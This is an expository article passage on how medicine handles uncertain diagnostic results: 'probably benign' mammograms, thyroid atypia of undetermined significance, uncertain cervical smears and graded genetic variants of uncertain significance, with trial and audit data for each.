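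In the single-centre audit, five cancers among the 168 women who did not return would have pushed the rate above the 2% limit. The audit therefore supports that limit only if these women were at most slightly more likely to have cancer than those who did return.

Attendance also falls over time. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which 83% of patients came to the six-month scan, 76% to the 12-month scan and 54% to the 24-month scan. *Mammographic follow-up of low-suspicion lesions* (1991) reported a similar decline, from 88% at four months to 47% at three years. AuntMinnie's *BI-RADS 3 category presents follow-up challenges* reports that even in a clinical trial, where patients are usually more committed, only 791 of 1,114 women (71%) returned for their short-term follow-up.

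The first follow-up scan seems to matter more than later ones. In Berg and colleagues' study, only 6% of women attended at 6, 12 and 24 months, but many didn't need to, because radiologists had reclassified 46% of the findings they saw at six months as negative or benign. Doctors had also diagnosed 58% of the cancers by the six-month visit. In Polat and colleagues' study, they had found all five cancers by the first follow-up. The 30.6% of lesions with no follow-up scan are therefore more troubling than the low share with a complete set.

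In the Thai study, by contrast, Chansangrat and Keeratibharat found no cancers in the first six months, and they suggest waiting a year before the first follow-up. Their advice rests on eight cancers and covers only women at average risk whose finding appears on screening ultrasound. Their radiologists also put 38% of all the women they screened in category 3, so the group probably includes many findings that were never in much doubt. The American data are a better guide for mammograms. RSNA reports that 12% of the invasive cancers diagnosed within six months had already spread to the lymph nodes, counting only patients whose nodes doctors had checked.

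The 2% limit doesn't suit every patient either. Berg's preliminary results suggested that for women who had already had breast cancer, the chance that a "probably benign" finding was cancer could be as high as 15%. At that risk, the same image would warrant a biopsy.

### How radiologists misuse the category

Lee and colleagues report that radiologists often put a finding in category 3 when they don't know what to do with it, and that they disagree considerably about which findings belong there. In one study they describe, Chae and colleagues reclassified screening ultrasounds using the stricter criteria of a large trial. The category changed for 225 patients, to "benign" for 213 and to "suspicious" for only 12. Most of the mistakes were therefore excess caution, which led to repeat scans that the patients did not need.

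The rarer error, calling a suspicious finding "probably benign", is more dangerous. Michaels and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with a smooth oval mass that had grown from 3 by 2 millimetres to 5 by 6 in a year. Growth alone should have led to a biopsy, but the radiologist called the mass "probably benign" because its shape looked harmless and the ultrasound was clear. Six months later, a biopsy found invasive cancer.

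Sometimes category 3 is reasonable but the wait is too long. Michaels and colleagues describe another patient, aged 58, who had a breast injury. The radiologist suspected fat necrosis, a harmless patch of dead fatty tissue that normally shrinks fairly quickly. A follow-up scan six months later showed no improvement, and a biopsy found cancer. When Michaels and colleagues suspect fat necrosis, they prefer to scan again after six to eight weeks, because by then they can usually measure a change. The standard six-month wait was wrong for this patient because a much earlier scan could have checked the radiologist's specific explanation.

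A third misuse is to assign category 3 without a work-up. Under BI-RADS, radiologists should not give category 3 on the basis of a screening mammogram alone, since extra imaging might show at once that a mass is a harmless cyst, or that it needs a biopsy. Not all radiologists follow this rule. In Brazil, 1.8% of the women screened in 2018, more than 14,000, got a category 3 result directly from screening. The trial in which 71% returned also included women whose radiologists had skipped the extra imaging. None of these women proved to have cancer, which suggests that radiologists mostly skipped it for findings they could have called benign.

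Better images reduce the need for the "probably benign" category. Lee and colleagues cite a study of three-dimensional mammography, which makes it easier to see that an apparent asymmetry is normal overlapping tissue. Over three years, the share of diagnostic mammograms in category 3 fell from 33% to 16%, while the share in categories 4 and 5 stayed the same. Many patients who would once have had two years of follow-up got a normal report instead. At least some of the earlier "probably benign" reports were therefore due more to the limits of the images than to anything in the breast.

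Regular checks could expose misuse, but until recently they were not a standard requirement. The FDA's yearly audit covers how often radiologists recall women, how many cancers they find and how often a positive reading proves to be cancer. It doesn't show whether fewer than 2% of a radiologist's "probably benign" findings prove to be cancer. The 2025 BI-RADS manual adds the outcomes of new category 3 findings to its basic audit. A cancer rate well above 2% would suggest that a radiologist is using the category for suspicious findings, and a rate near zero would suggest that many of the patients didn't need follow-up. Facilities should also check the images, because the single-centre audit found an acceptable cancer rate even though 16% of the lesions lacked the features that earlier studies had validated.

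### Do women return to screening afterwards?

An uncertain result can also affect whether a woman keeps going for mammograms. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarises a study by Miglioretti and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records of about 3.5 million US screening mammograms from 2005 to 2017, in more than a million women aged 40 to 73. About 345,000 of the mammograms were false positives (Physician's Weekly, 2024), meaning that the radiologist asked for follow-up but the woman did not have cancer.

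Among women with a normal result, 77% returned for screening within 30 months. The figure was 67% after a false alarm that led to a biopsy recommendation and 61% after one that led to a short-interval follow-up, the usual advice for a "probably benign" finding. It was 56% among women who got that advice after two screening mammograms in a row.

Patient Care Online's *A False Positive Breast Cancer Screening Result Discourages Future Mammography* reports that women's chance of returning fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points after extra imaging alone, 10 after a biopsy recommendation and 15.9 after a recommendation for short-interval follow-up. So an "incomplete" report barely reduces later attendance when more images settle the question, while a "probably benign" result, with its short-interval follow-up, seems to discourage women more than a biopsy recommendation does.

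One possible reason is that a biopsy usually gives an answer within days, whereas a woman with a "probably benign" finding may wait two years for one. The study can't confirm this, since it compared women who had different findings and may have differed in other ways. Another possible explanation is that women in follow-up are already having regular mammograms and see no need for a separate screening appointment. That effect should fade once follow-up ends, but Miglioretti told AuntMinnie, in *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results*, that these women were still the least likely to return after five years.

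The drop in return visits matters because, as Miglioretti notes, women with a false-positive result have a higher risk of breast cancer later, especially if the finding leads to a diagnosis of benign breast disease. The "probably benign" category spares many women a biopsy, but for every 100 who get this kind of false alarm, about 16 fewer return to screening than after a normal result. If cancers go unnoticed in later years, some of the benefit of avoiding biopsies is lost.

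Some clinics try to keep these women coming back. Miglioretti advises anxious women to ask for a reading on the spot, which some facilities offer along with same-day extra imaging, and advises doctors to explain false alarms carefully (Medical Xpress, 2024). At Michaels and colleagues' hospital in Boston, radiologists tell each patient in person what "probably benign" means, how likely cancer is and why she needs to come back. After losing track of a third of its patients, the institution in the single-centre audit began giving out a leaflet on the category and booking follow-up scans automatically.

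## How do cytology laboratories limit the use of their indeterminate category?

Cytologists who examine thyroid cells use the category "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS) for samples that look abnormal but fit no diagnosis. It draws the same complaint as "probably benign" on a mammogram, that examiners fall back on it when they don't know what else to write. Cytologists have gone further than radiologists in trying to control this, with guidelines that limit how often a laboratory should use the category.

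Thyroid nodules are lumps in the thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck. Bagıs, Can and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)* that ultrasound finds them in more than 60% of adults, and that more than 90% are harmless. To find cancers, a doctor draws cells from the more suspicious nodules with a fine needle, and a cytologist puts each sample in one of the six categories of the Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology. The system grew out of a 2007 conference in Bethesda, Maryland, and reached its third edition in 2023.

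| Category | What the cytologist sees | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | Too little readable material | Another needle sample |
| Benign | Harmless cells | Monitoring |
| AUS | Something abnormal, but not enough for a category below | Another sample, a molecular test, monitoring or surgery |
| Follicular neoplasm | A probable tumour that could be benign or malignant | A molecular test or surgery |
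| Suspicious for malignancy | Probable cancer | Surgery |
| Malignant | Cancer | Usually surgery |

In practice, nondiagnostic reports, which describe a problem with the sample, overlap with AUS reports, which describe the cells. The situations that Bagıs and colleagues list as AUS include a sample with very few cells, most of them in a worrying arrangement, and changes that may come from how the laboratory prepared the slide.

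This overlap helps to explain why a second sample often gives a definite result. At Kuma Hospital in Japan, doctors took another sample from about a fifth of the 304 nodules that cytologists reported as AUS in 2020, and 62% of the resampled nodules were reclassified as "benign" or "malignant". Unlike a repeated hormone test, a second needle sample contains different cells.

### How often is too often?

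A cytologist who reports AUS avoids both calling a cancer benign and calling a harmless nodule malignant, but the patient may then have to undergo another needle biopsy, an expensive test or an operation.

Laboratories differ widely in how often they use the category. *Prevalence of Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS) in Thyroid Fine Needle Aspirations* (Ozcan, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from 1% to over 20% of samples. Differences between patients could explain some of this variation, but they are much less likely to explain variation between colleagues. *Atypia of undetermined significance and ThyroSeq v3-positive call rates* (2024) reports that in a single laboratory with 7,535 samples, the rate ranged from 9.9% for one cytologist to 36.8% for another. Unless the second cytologist received far harder cases, a patient's chance of an uncertain result depended heavily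 on who read the slide.

The Bethesda system recommends that AUS make up no more than 10% of samples. At Kuma Hospital the share was 4.3% of 7,073 samples, but Bagıs and colleagues found 17.6% at their hospital in Turkey, and the laboratory with the 36.8% cytologist averaged 17.5%. (Laboratories that publish on overuse may be the ones that have a problem with it.)

According to *Exploring the atypia of undetermined significance* (2024), the 10% ceiling "lacks supporting data". A single ceiling is also hard to justify in principle, because a hospital that treats more cancer should see more ambiguous cells. A cytologist who has reached the limit has to put the next doubtful sample in another category. Calling it benign risks missing a cancer, and moving it up a category risks an unnecessary operation. A cap on how often an AI system may abstain would create the same pressure to give another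 answer in doubtful cases.

The 2023 edition added a second control, a suggested maximum of three AUS diagnoses for every malignant one. This partly allows for differences between hospitals, because a laboratory with twice as many malignant diagnoses could report AUS twice as often. The laboratory whose AUS rate averaged 17.5% reported 3.8% of its samples as malignant, so its ratio was 4.6. If its malignant diagnoses stayed the same, it would have to cut its AUS rate to about 11% to meet the target.

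A laboratory can meet one of the two limits and miss the other. At Ozcan and colleagues' hospital, the yearly AUS rate had risen from 10.3% to 24.7% before the laboratory adopted the 2023 edition. The following year it fell to 19.7%, still almost double the ceiling, while the ratio of AUS to malignant diagnoses fell from 4.74 to 2.98, just inside the target. The share of samples diagnosed as malignant, calculated from these figures, also rose from about 5% to nearly 7%. Without that rise, the ratio would have fallen only to about 3.8. The laboratory met the ratio target partly because it diagnosed more cancer, which may have had nothing to do with how it used AUS.

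### Molecular results as feedback

Neither control shows whether a particular AUS report was justified. To check this, some laboratories use the results of molecular tests, which look for genetic changes in the sampled cells. One such test, ThyroSeq v3, is commonly used in the US after an AUS report. If a cytologist reports AUS often and few of those samples test positive, they are probably labelling harmless cells as atypical. If many test positive, some of the samples probably belonged in a higher category.

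In the laboratory with 7,535 samples, 24% of molecular results were positive, ranging from 13% to 35.6% among individual cytologists. Combined with the AUS rates, these figures suggested that some cytologists were calling benign samples atypical and that fewer were understating more serious findings. Cytologists can learn from molecular results without waiting for an operation, even when surgeons never remove the nodule.

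But these measures can conflict. *Exploring the atypia of undetermined significance* covers seven cytologists who read 2,248 samples and reported 21% of them as AUS. Their ratios of AUS to malignant diagnoses ranged from 2.8 to 7.3, and the share of positive molecular results from 11% to 41%. Cytologists with higher ratios tended to have a higher share of positive results, whereas overuse of AUS should lower that share. Seven cytologists are too few to establish whether a high ratio indicates overuse, but the result is a good reason not to judge a cytologist by the ratio alone.

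### Splitting the category

Laboratories have also tried to make AUS more informative. The Bethesda system used to offer two names for the category, AUS and "follicular lesion of undetermined significance", and treated them as synonyms. Some laboratories instead used AUS for abnormal cell nuclei and the other name for abnormal arrangements of cells. *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS-Nuclear)* (Słowińska-Klencka, Popowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors soon noticed that cancer was about twice as common in the group with abnormal nuclei. The 2023 edition dropped the second name and officially split AUS into "AUS-nuclear" and "AUS-other". Geneticists have tried something similar with uncertain variants.

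AUS-nuclear covers changes such as grooved or misshapen nuclei, which suggest papillary cancer, the most common thyroid cancer. AUS-other covers unusual arrangements of cells, large cells called oncocytes, and atypical immune cells. *Cytology and Histology of Thyroid Nodules* (Cochand-Priollet and Maleki, 2023) gives the risk of malignancy (the share of cases that prove to be cancer) as 36 to 44% for AUS-nuclear and 15 to 23% for AUS-other.

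Splitting AUS into AUS-nuclear and AUS-other separates patients with different risks of cancer. In Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues' series from Poland, 28.9% of the AUS-nuclear nodules that surgeons removed were cancer, compared with 12.2% of the removed AUS-other nodules. The AUS-nuclear rate was about the same as the 27.8% for "follicular neoplasm", the next category up. The single category had therefore combined patients who could reasonably consider surgery with others who could more comfortably wait.

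A finer division might work even better. Bagıs and colleagues scored nuclei from 0 to 3 for abnormal features, and 64% of the removed nodules with the top score were cancer. A doctor who relied on the label alone would still misjudge many patients, because the risk also depends heavily on the ultrasound image. In the Polish series, 78.3% of removed AUS-nuclear nodules were cancer if they looked high-risk on ultrasound, but only 12.9% if they looked low-risk. Of the AUS-other nodules that looked high-risk, 40.7% were cancer, so a worrying image can outweigh the milder label.

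### Why surgical figures exaggerate the risk

These percentages come mainly from nodules that surgeons removed, because a pathologist needs the whole nodule to be certain what it was. Surgeons usually remove AUS nodules only when the ultrasound looks suspicious, a molecular test is positive or the nodule is growing. The resulting verification bias makes the category look more dangerous than it is.

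In *Surgical outcomes of Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology*, 49.4% of thyroid nodules classified as atypia of undetermined significance were cancerous. The researchers attribute this rate partly to counting only patients who had surgery. *Malignancy risk score in thyroid nodules with atypia of undetermined significance cytology* reports a cancer rate of 43.7% among 357 patients, all of whom also had surgery. The Bethesda system's own estimate is 22%, with an expected range of 13 to 30%, according to *Hashimoto Thyroiditis Modifies the Association Between Nuclear Atypia and Malignancy*.

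Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues deal with the problem by reporting the cancer rate as a range. For the lower figure, they divide the confirmed cancers by all the nodules in a category, as if every nodule left in place were harmless. For the upper figure, they count only nodules from patients who had surgery.

| Category | Cancer among all nodules | Cancer among removed nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | 0.4% | 3.5% |
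| Benign | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| AUS-other | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| AUS-nuclear | 10.5% | 28.9% |
| Follicular neoplasm | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| Suspicious for malignancy | 79.6% | 90.1% |
| Malignant | 86.3% | 100% |

The figures in the two columns are nearly equal for "follicular neoplasm" because most of those patients had surgery. For AUS-other, the second figure is more than five times the first. The true risk lies somewhere between the two. AUS-nuclear is riskier than AUS-other in both columns, so the case for the split doesn't depend on which column is more accurate.

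The better surgeons are at choosing which nodules to remove, the more the cancer rate among removed nodules overstates the risk for a patient who has just received an AUS report. In a Japanese series of 10,716 nodules, cytologists reported 236 as AUS, and surgeons removed 39 of those within a year. Of the 39, 31 were cancer, which is 79% of the nodules removed but 13% of all those reported as AUS. If 5% of the nodules left in place were also cancer, the true risk would be about 17%.

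Researchers can also estimate the risk of malignancy from molecular test results. For the seven cytologists mentioned earlier, this estimate was 19%, compared with 36% by the usual method.

Some of this bias remains in the Bethesda figures. The 2023 edition draws on follow-up and other evidence as well as surgery, but Cochand-Priollet and Maleki attribute its high risks for AUS and for nondiagnostic samples (13%) to surgical selection. An unreadable sample is hardly evidence of cancer, and patients who have surgery after one usually have another reason for it. The figures also depend on what counts as cancer. In 2016, experts reclassified one slow-growing thyroid tumour as not cancer, and many such tumours are first reported as AUS. When Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues excluded this tumour and similar low-risk ones, the upper figure for AUS as a whole fell from 17.7% to 14.8%.

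An inflated figure can also perpetuate itself. A patient who hears "about half of these are cancer" is more likely to choose surgery than one who hears "about one in seven", though both could describe the same category. A laboratory that prints a risk on its reports should therefore say whether it applies to everyone with that result or only to those who had surgery.

### The uncertain cervical smear

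An AUS report leaves the doctor and patient with several possible next steps. Two randomised trials have compared the options for an uncertain cervical smear. The Bethesda system for smears has a category called "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance" (ASC-US), which more than two million American women a year were receiving by 2001. Doctors worry that some of these women have CIN3, a severe precancer that can turn into cancer if untreated.

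Cervical cytologists report the more worrying indeterminate smears separately, as "cannot rule out a high-grade lesion" (ASC-H). According to MDedge's *Atypical squamous cells*, 5% of women with ASC-US have CIN3, compared with 24% of those with ASC-H and 38% of those with a definite high-grade smear. But Origoni, Cristoforoni and colleagues (2012) note in *HPV-DNA testing for cervical cancer precursors* that even expert cytologists often disagree about the ASC-US label.

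Doctors had three main options after an uncertain smear result. They could send every woman for colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and takes samples from suspicious areas. They could repeat the smear and refer only women whose results were still abnormal. Or they could test for the high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and refer only women who tested positive. The laboratory can run the HPV test automatically after an uncertain result, which is called reflex testing.

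The US National Cancer Institute compared these options in the ASCUS/LSIL Triage Study (ALTS), which randomised 3,488 women with ASC-US. All of them had a smear every six months for two years and a colposcopy at the end, so that the researchers could count the precancers each approach had missed. *Results of a randomized trial on the management of cytology interpretations* reports that by then, doctors had diagnosed CIN3 in 8 to 9% of the women in every group.

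| First step | Women referred for colposcopy | Share of CIN3 cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate colposcopy | 100% | 53.6% |
| HPV test | 55.6% | 72.3% |
| Repeat smears, with referral only for a high-grade result | 12.3% | 54.6% |

The researchers had planned to judge the other two against immediate colposcopy, but it found barely half of the cases. Some of the rest may have developed during the two years, but the researchers concluded that colposcopy was missing precancers.

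They therefore also calculated how well each test picked out the women with CIN3, whether or not the colposcopy then found it. A single HPV test at the start was positive in 92.4% of the women who had CIN3 at any point in the trial. Repeat smears could match this only if doctors referred women for even a slight abnormality. That approach picked out 95.4% of the women with CIN3, but it took two visits and sent 67.1% of women for colposcopy.

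The HPV test is useful mainly because a negative result makes CIN3 or worse very unlikely. *Comparison of three management strategies for patients with atypical squamous cells* (2001) reports that in the first round of ALTS, 5.1% of the women had CIN3, and the test was positive in 56.1% of all women and 96.3% of those with CIN3 or worse. By these figures, a positive result raises the risk only from about 5% to 9%, but a negative one lowers it to about 0.4%. Almost half of the women could therefore avoid a colposcopy at very little risk.

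A repeat smear gives a less stable answer. French (2003) reports in *HPV Triage for ASC-US Pap Results Makes Sense* that only 32% of the women's second smears, taken about two months after the first, showed ASC-US again. French also notes that nobody in the trial developed invasive cancer.

### The same choice in routine care

ALTS took place under close supervision at four American clinical centres. ASC-US-COL, a trial in Medellín, Colombia, tested the same three options in ordinary clinics. The researchers randomised 2,661 women aged 20 to 69 with a first ASC-US result and left the women's care to their usual doctors. After two years they invited everyone back for a smear and an HPV test, with a standardised colposcopy if either was abnormal. Agudelo, Torres-González and colleagues (2024) report in *Comparison of Hybribio-H13 and Hybrid Capture® 2 human papillomavirus tests* that 80% attended.

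Sánchez (2017), who led the trial, presented these results for CIN3 or worse in *Recomendaciones de uso de la vacuna y de la prueba del VPH*.

| First step | Women | Had a colposcopy | Cases found in routine care | Smears, colposcopies and biopsies per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate colposcopy | 882 | 88% | 7 of 18 (39%) | 2.8 |
| Smears at 6 and 12 months | 890 | 42% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 2.3 |
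| HPV test | 889 | 52% | 11 of 14 (79%) | 2.1 |

Routine care missed 3 of 14 cases after an HPV test and 11 of 18 after immediate colposcopy. These numbers are small, so the risk of missing a case with the HPV test could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 87% of the risk with immediate colposcopy. When moderate and severe precancers were counted together, the groups' miss rates were much closer, and every approach missed more than 60%. Some moderate precancers disappear without treatment, which makes that figure less alarming.

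In both trials, doctors found a larger share of severe precancers when they examined fewer women, possibly because they look harder and take more samples when they know a woman has a high-risk virus. The Colombian figures support this only weakly. Among women who had a colposcopy, 68% in the HPV group also had a biopsy, compared with 64% in the immediate colposcopy group.

### What a fixed next step can and cannot do

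A reflex test has a practical advantage over a repeat appointment, because the patient doesn't have to do anything. ALTS ran its HPV test on liquid left over from the smear (Sherman, Carreon and Schiffman, 2006, *Performance of cytology and human papillomavirus testing*). In Colombia, the researchers took the sample when women enrolled, and 887 of the 889 women in the HPV group got a result. In the repeat-smear group, they could find a follow-up result for only 702 of 890. Some of the other women may have had a smear whose record nobody could retrieve, but many probably never had one.

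With a fixed rule, doctors also know when they can stop investigating. Women with a negative HPV test averaged 1.2 further procedures over two years, compared with 3.3 for women with a positive one. Doctors didn't follow the rule strictly, though. In the HPV group, 361 women tested positive at the start but 462 had a colposcopy, so at least 101 had one without a positive initial test. Later abnormal smears may explain some of these.

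Neither trial included a group whose doctors could choose the next step case by case. The results are therefore good evidence that a standing instruction to do an HPV test is better than one to send everyone for colposcopy, but they can't show that either instruction is better than a doctor's judgement. They do show that examining everyone immediately was not the safest instruction, even though it intuitively seems to be. Nobody could have learned this from the category's risk of malignancy alone.

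The best instruction also depends on local conditions. *High-risk human papillomavirus genotyping in women with atypical squamous cells* (Ittiamornlert, Jareemit and colleagues, 2023) reports that US guidelines recommend either a reflex HPV test or a repeat smear after a year for women with ASC-US, and that 32% to 85% of these women test positive, depending on the study. At 85%, the test would spare only about one woman in seven a colposcopy. In the paper's own sample of 376 women in Thailand, 64% tested positive, and 5 of the 134 who tested negative (3.7%) had a high-grade lesion. Many Thai doctors send women straight to colposcopy, which the public health system pays for.

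## Does dividing uncertain genetic results into grades make them more useful?

Cytologists divide AUS by what they see in the cells, while some genetics laboratories divide their uncertain category by how strongly the evidence points to harm. A genetic test compares a patient's DNA with a reference sequence and finds differences, called variants, most of which are harmless. Laboratories widely use five classes that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. The classes are benign, likely benign, variant of uncertain significance (VUS), likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing).

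The VUS class covers a much wider range of probabilities than the others. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* that "likely pathogenic" means 90 to 99% confidence that a variant causes disease, and "likely benign" means the same confidence that it doesn't. Any variant with a 10 to 90% chance of causing disease is a VUS, so one with a 15% chance gets the same label as one with an 80% chance.

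These percentages describe the variant, not the patient. Laner (2026) stresses in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* that whether a variant can cause a disease is a separate question from whether it explains a particular person's illness. Many people with a pathogenic variant in a cancer gene never get cancer.

Genetic tests often find a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Rehm, Alaimo and colleagues (2023), in *The landscape of reported VUS in multi-gene panel and genomic testing*, collected more than 1.5 million results from 19 North American laboratories. Among tests that covered a panel of genes chosen for a group of diseases, 32.6% found at least one VUS and no cause for the illness. That share rose with panel size, from 6% for panels of 2 to 10 genes to 76% for panels of more than 200.

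### How evidence adds up to a class

Geneticists grade each piece of evidence by strength. In the points system that Laner describes, supporting evidence of harm earns 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8. Evidence that a variant is harmless earns negative points. The scale starts from a 10% chance that the variant is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08, so three points multiply them by 9, which makes the odds even.

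The probabilities in this table follow from that rule. The three VUS grades use the boundaries that Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose in *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance*.

| Points | Class or grade | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Benign or likely benign | 5% or less |
| 0 to 1 | VUS-low | 10 to 19% |
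| 2 to 3 | VUS-mid | 32 to 50% |
| 4 to 5 | VUS-high | 68 to 81% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90 to 99% |
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Over 99% |

For example, one of Shin and colleagues' patients was a 23-year-old woman with a widened aorta and displaced lenses in both eyes, which are typical of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue. She also had a variant in *FBN1*, the gene that usually causes it. Under the earlier rules for this gene, the variant scored 3 points, which made it a VUS. It got one point for its rarity in the general population, one because changes of this type in *FBN1* often cause disease, and one for her symptoms.

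New guidance in 2024 raised the score for her symptoms from 1 point to 5, because about 91% of people who meet the diagnostic criteria for Marfan syndrome have a harmful *FBN1* variant. This brought the total to 7, which made the variant likely pathogenic, with a probability of about 95%. A laboratory that received her blood sample without a description of her symptoms would have counted only 2 points and still called the variant a VUS. Specific missing information could therefore settle some VUS reports, as it can for an incomplete mammogram.

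### A standard that is still a draft

According to the guidance for submitting laboratories from ClinVar, a public database of variants funded by the US government, the 2015 guidelines let laboratories divide the class of variants of uncertain significance (VUS) but give no criteria for doing so. The next edition, SVC v4.0, will define VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high for all laboratories. ACMG (2025) plans to keep the five main classes and base them on points.

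SVC v4.0 is still a draft. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), one of the organisations developing it, began the third phase of the pilot on 14 July 2026, according to its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen warns laboratories not to use the pilot's calculator for patients.

In an earlier phase, experts at clinical laboratories classified 30 test variants from the same evidence, with about 26 verdicts on each. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* that for 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the verdicts agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain. On the five-level scale, agreement was below 80% for three variants. Grading the VUS class, which makes seven levels, added only one more. Laboratories will probably disagree more in practice, because they won't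 all have the same evidence.

### What became of each grade

The best evidence on whether the grades are informative comes from four US laboratories that had each used their own version for at least ten years: Baylor Genetics, Labcorp, Quest Diagnostics and the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine at Mass General Brigham. Bennett and colleagues took 151,368 variants from these laboratories and compared each variant's first class during the study with its latest. The study periods ranged from about two to seven years.

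| First grade | Variants that changed | Became benign or likely benign | Moved to another VUS grade | Became likely pathogenic or pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-high | 519 | 2 | 300 | 217 |
| VUS-mid | 2,218 | 405 | 1,730 | 83 |
| VUS-low | 893 | 804 | 89 | 0 |

VUS-high variants changed most often, at 10.2%. Working back from the final totals gives about 6% for VUS-mid and 5% for VUS-low. In every grade, more variants moved towards benign than towards pathogenic, by 1.4 to 1 for VUS-high, 6 to 1 for VUS-mid and 9 to 1 for VUS-low.

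The ratio for VUS-high is misleading because almost all downward moves from that grade ended in VUS-mid or VUS-low, where the variant was still uncertain. Of the 219 VUS-high variants that reached a definite class, 217 (99%) turned out to be pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The share was 17% for VUS-mid and zero for VUS-low. A doctor who saw only "VUS" on the report could have known at most the average for all three grades, which was 20%.

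The zero applies to Mendelian disorders, which a fault in a single gene can cause. Laboratories later reclassified two VUS-low variants as risk alleles, which make a common disease somewhat more likely. One had been a VUS for a rare inherited form of diabetes and became a likely risk allele for type 2 diabetes.

The contrast between the grades comes partly from how they are defined. On the points scale, a variant with 5 points needs one more to become likely pathogenic but would have to lose six to become likely benign. For a variant with 0 points, the reverse is true. Even if new evidence were equally likely to point in either direction, more VUS-high than VUS-low variants would be reclassified as pathogenic.

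The bigger weakness is that the laboratories assessed most of the variants only once. Bennett and colleagues counted these as unchanged, which largely explains why 96.7% of all variants kept their class. Labcorp and Quest recorded every assessment, and among the variants they assessed at least twice, 12% changed class at Labcorp and 25% at Quest. The chance that reassessing a VUS-high variant would change its class is therefore probably higher than 10.2%. The zero for VUS-low variants doesn't prove that they are all harmless, because nobody reassessed most of them. The reassessed variants may also have been unusual, for example because another patient had the same one.

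Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by reassessing all 72 *FBN1* variants that their hospital in Seoul had reported as VUS. On reassessment, 25 of 32 VUS-high variants (78%) were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, compared with 15 of 25 VUS-mid variants (60%) and 1 of 10 VUS-low variants. The other five had no record of the original evidence. The one VUS-low exception is doubtful because the patient also had Turner syndrome, a chromosome disorder that can damage the heart and aorta, and the researchers thought it explained her condition better than Marfan syndrome did.

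The grades had the same order of risk in both studies, but the level of risk was very different. Among VUS-mid variants that reached a definite class, 83% were harmful in Seoul and 17% in the American laboratories. The Seoul patients all had suspected Marfan syndrome, and the new guidance gave much more weight to their symptoms. A grade therefore reliably shows which variants deserve attention first, but a laboratory can't give it the same percentage risk for every gene and every kind of patient.

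The American finding that no VUS-low variants proved harmful may not hold under SVC v4.0 either. The four laboratories reserved VUS-low for variants with some evidence of being harmless and put those with no evidence in VUS-mid. On the draft scale, a variant with no evidence scores 0, which places it in VUS-low. Bennett and colleagues expect many of their VUS-low variants to become likely benign under the new rules and some of their VUS-mid variants to become VUS-low. VUS-low would then lose some of its safest variants and gain others from VUS-mid, where 83 variants did prove harmful.

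### Which uncertain variants should a laboratory report?

In March 2026, ACMG's board approved voluntary guidance on when laboratories should report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) bases most of its advice on how likely the person was, before the test, to have a harmful variant. It advises laboratories to report any VUS that fits the reason for testing if the patient has symptoms, but generally to leave VUS out of reports for healthy people. The advice to leave them out applies to screening of the general population, sequencing of healthy newborns, incidental findings and carrier screening of one person. A strong family history can justify reporting a VUS to someone without symptoms.

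The statement allows some exceptions for VUS-high variants. Suppose a couple is planning a pregnancy, and one partner carries a pathogenic variant for a recessive disease, which a child gets only by inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. If the other partner has a VUS-high variant in the same gene, the laboratory can consider reporting it, with consent and counselling. The laboratory would not report that variant if the person had been screened alone.

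Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend printing the grade on reports. They also suggest moving VUS-low variants to a separate section, or leaving them out when the test was unlikely to find a cause and further investigation is unlikely to help. They give most testing for inherited cancer risk as an example. Baylor Genetics already omits VUS-low variants from its cancer panels unless the doctor asks for them, but it doesn't tell doctors whether the variants it does report are VUS-mid or VUS-high.

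The statement also encourages laboratories to name a specific next step when that step is likely to change the variant's class. For instance, testing both parents can show whether a variant is new in their child, which would be evidence that it is harmful. For a VUS in *GLA*, a gene for an enzyme, Rehm and colleagues suggest measuring the enzyme's activity in the patient.

Before finishing the guidance, the working group surveyed 828 people, mostly clinicians (393) and laboratory staff (346). A majority supported almost every proposal, and more than 60% favoured printing the grades and putting less relevant variants in a separate section. Among the proposals on when to report a VUS, only one failed to win a majority, with 46% support. It would have stopped laboratories from reporting uncertain findings from a microarray, a test for missing or extra stretches of DNA, when those findings were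 unrelated to the patient's symptoms or family history.

Patients and their representatives generally wanted laboratories to report VUS in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. Mighton and colleagues warn that this group may not represent most patients, because it had only 36 people and they came through advocacy organisations. But the survey's majorities are no better a guide to what patients want, because they mainly reflect the views of people who have to explain and follow up these results. The statement allows individual choice only as a rare exception, because offering it would require extensive counselling and customised tests.

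### Misread, unequal and seldom revised

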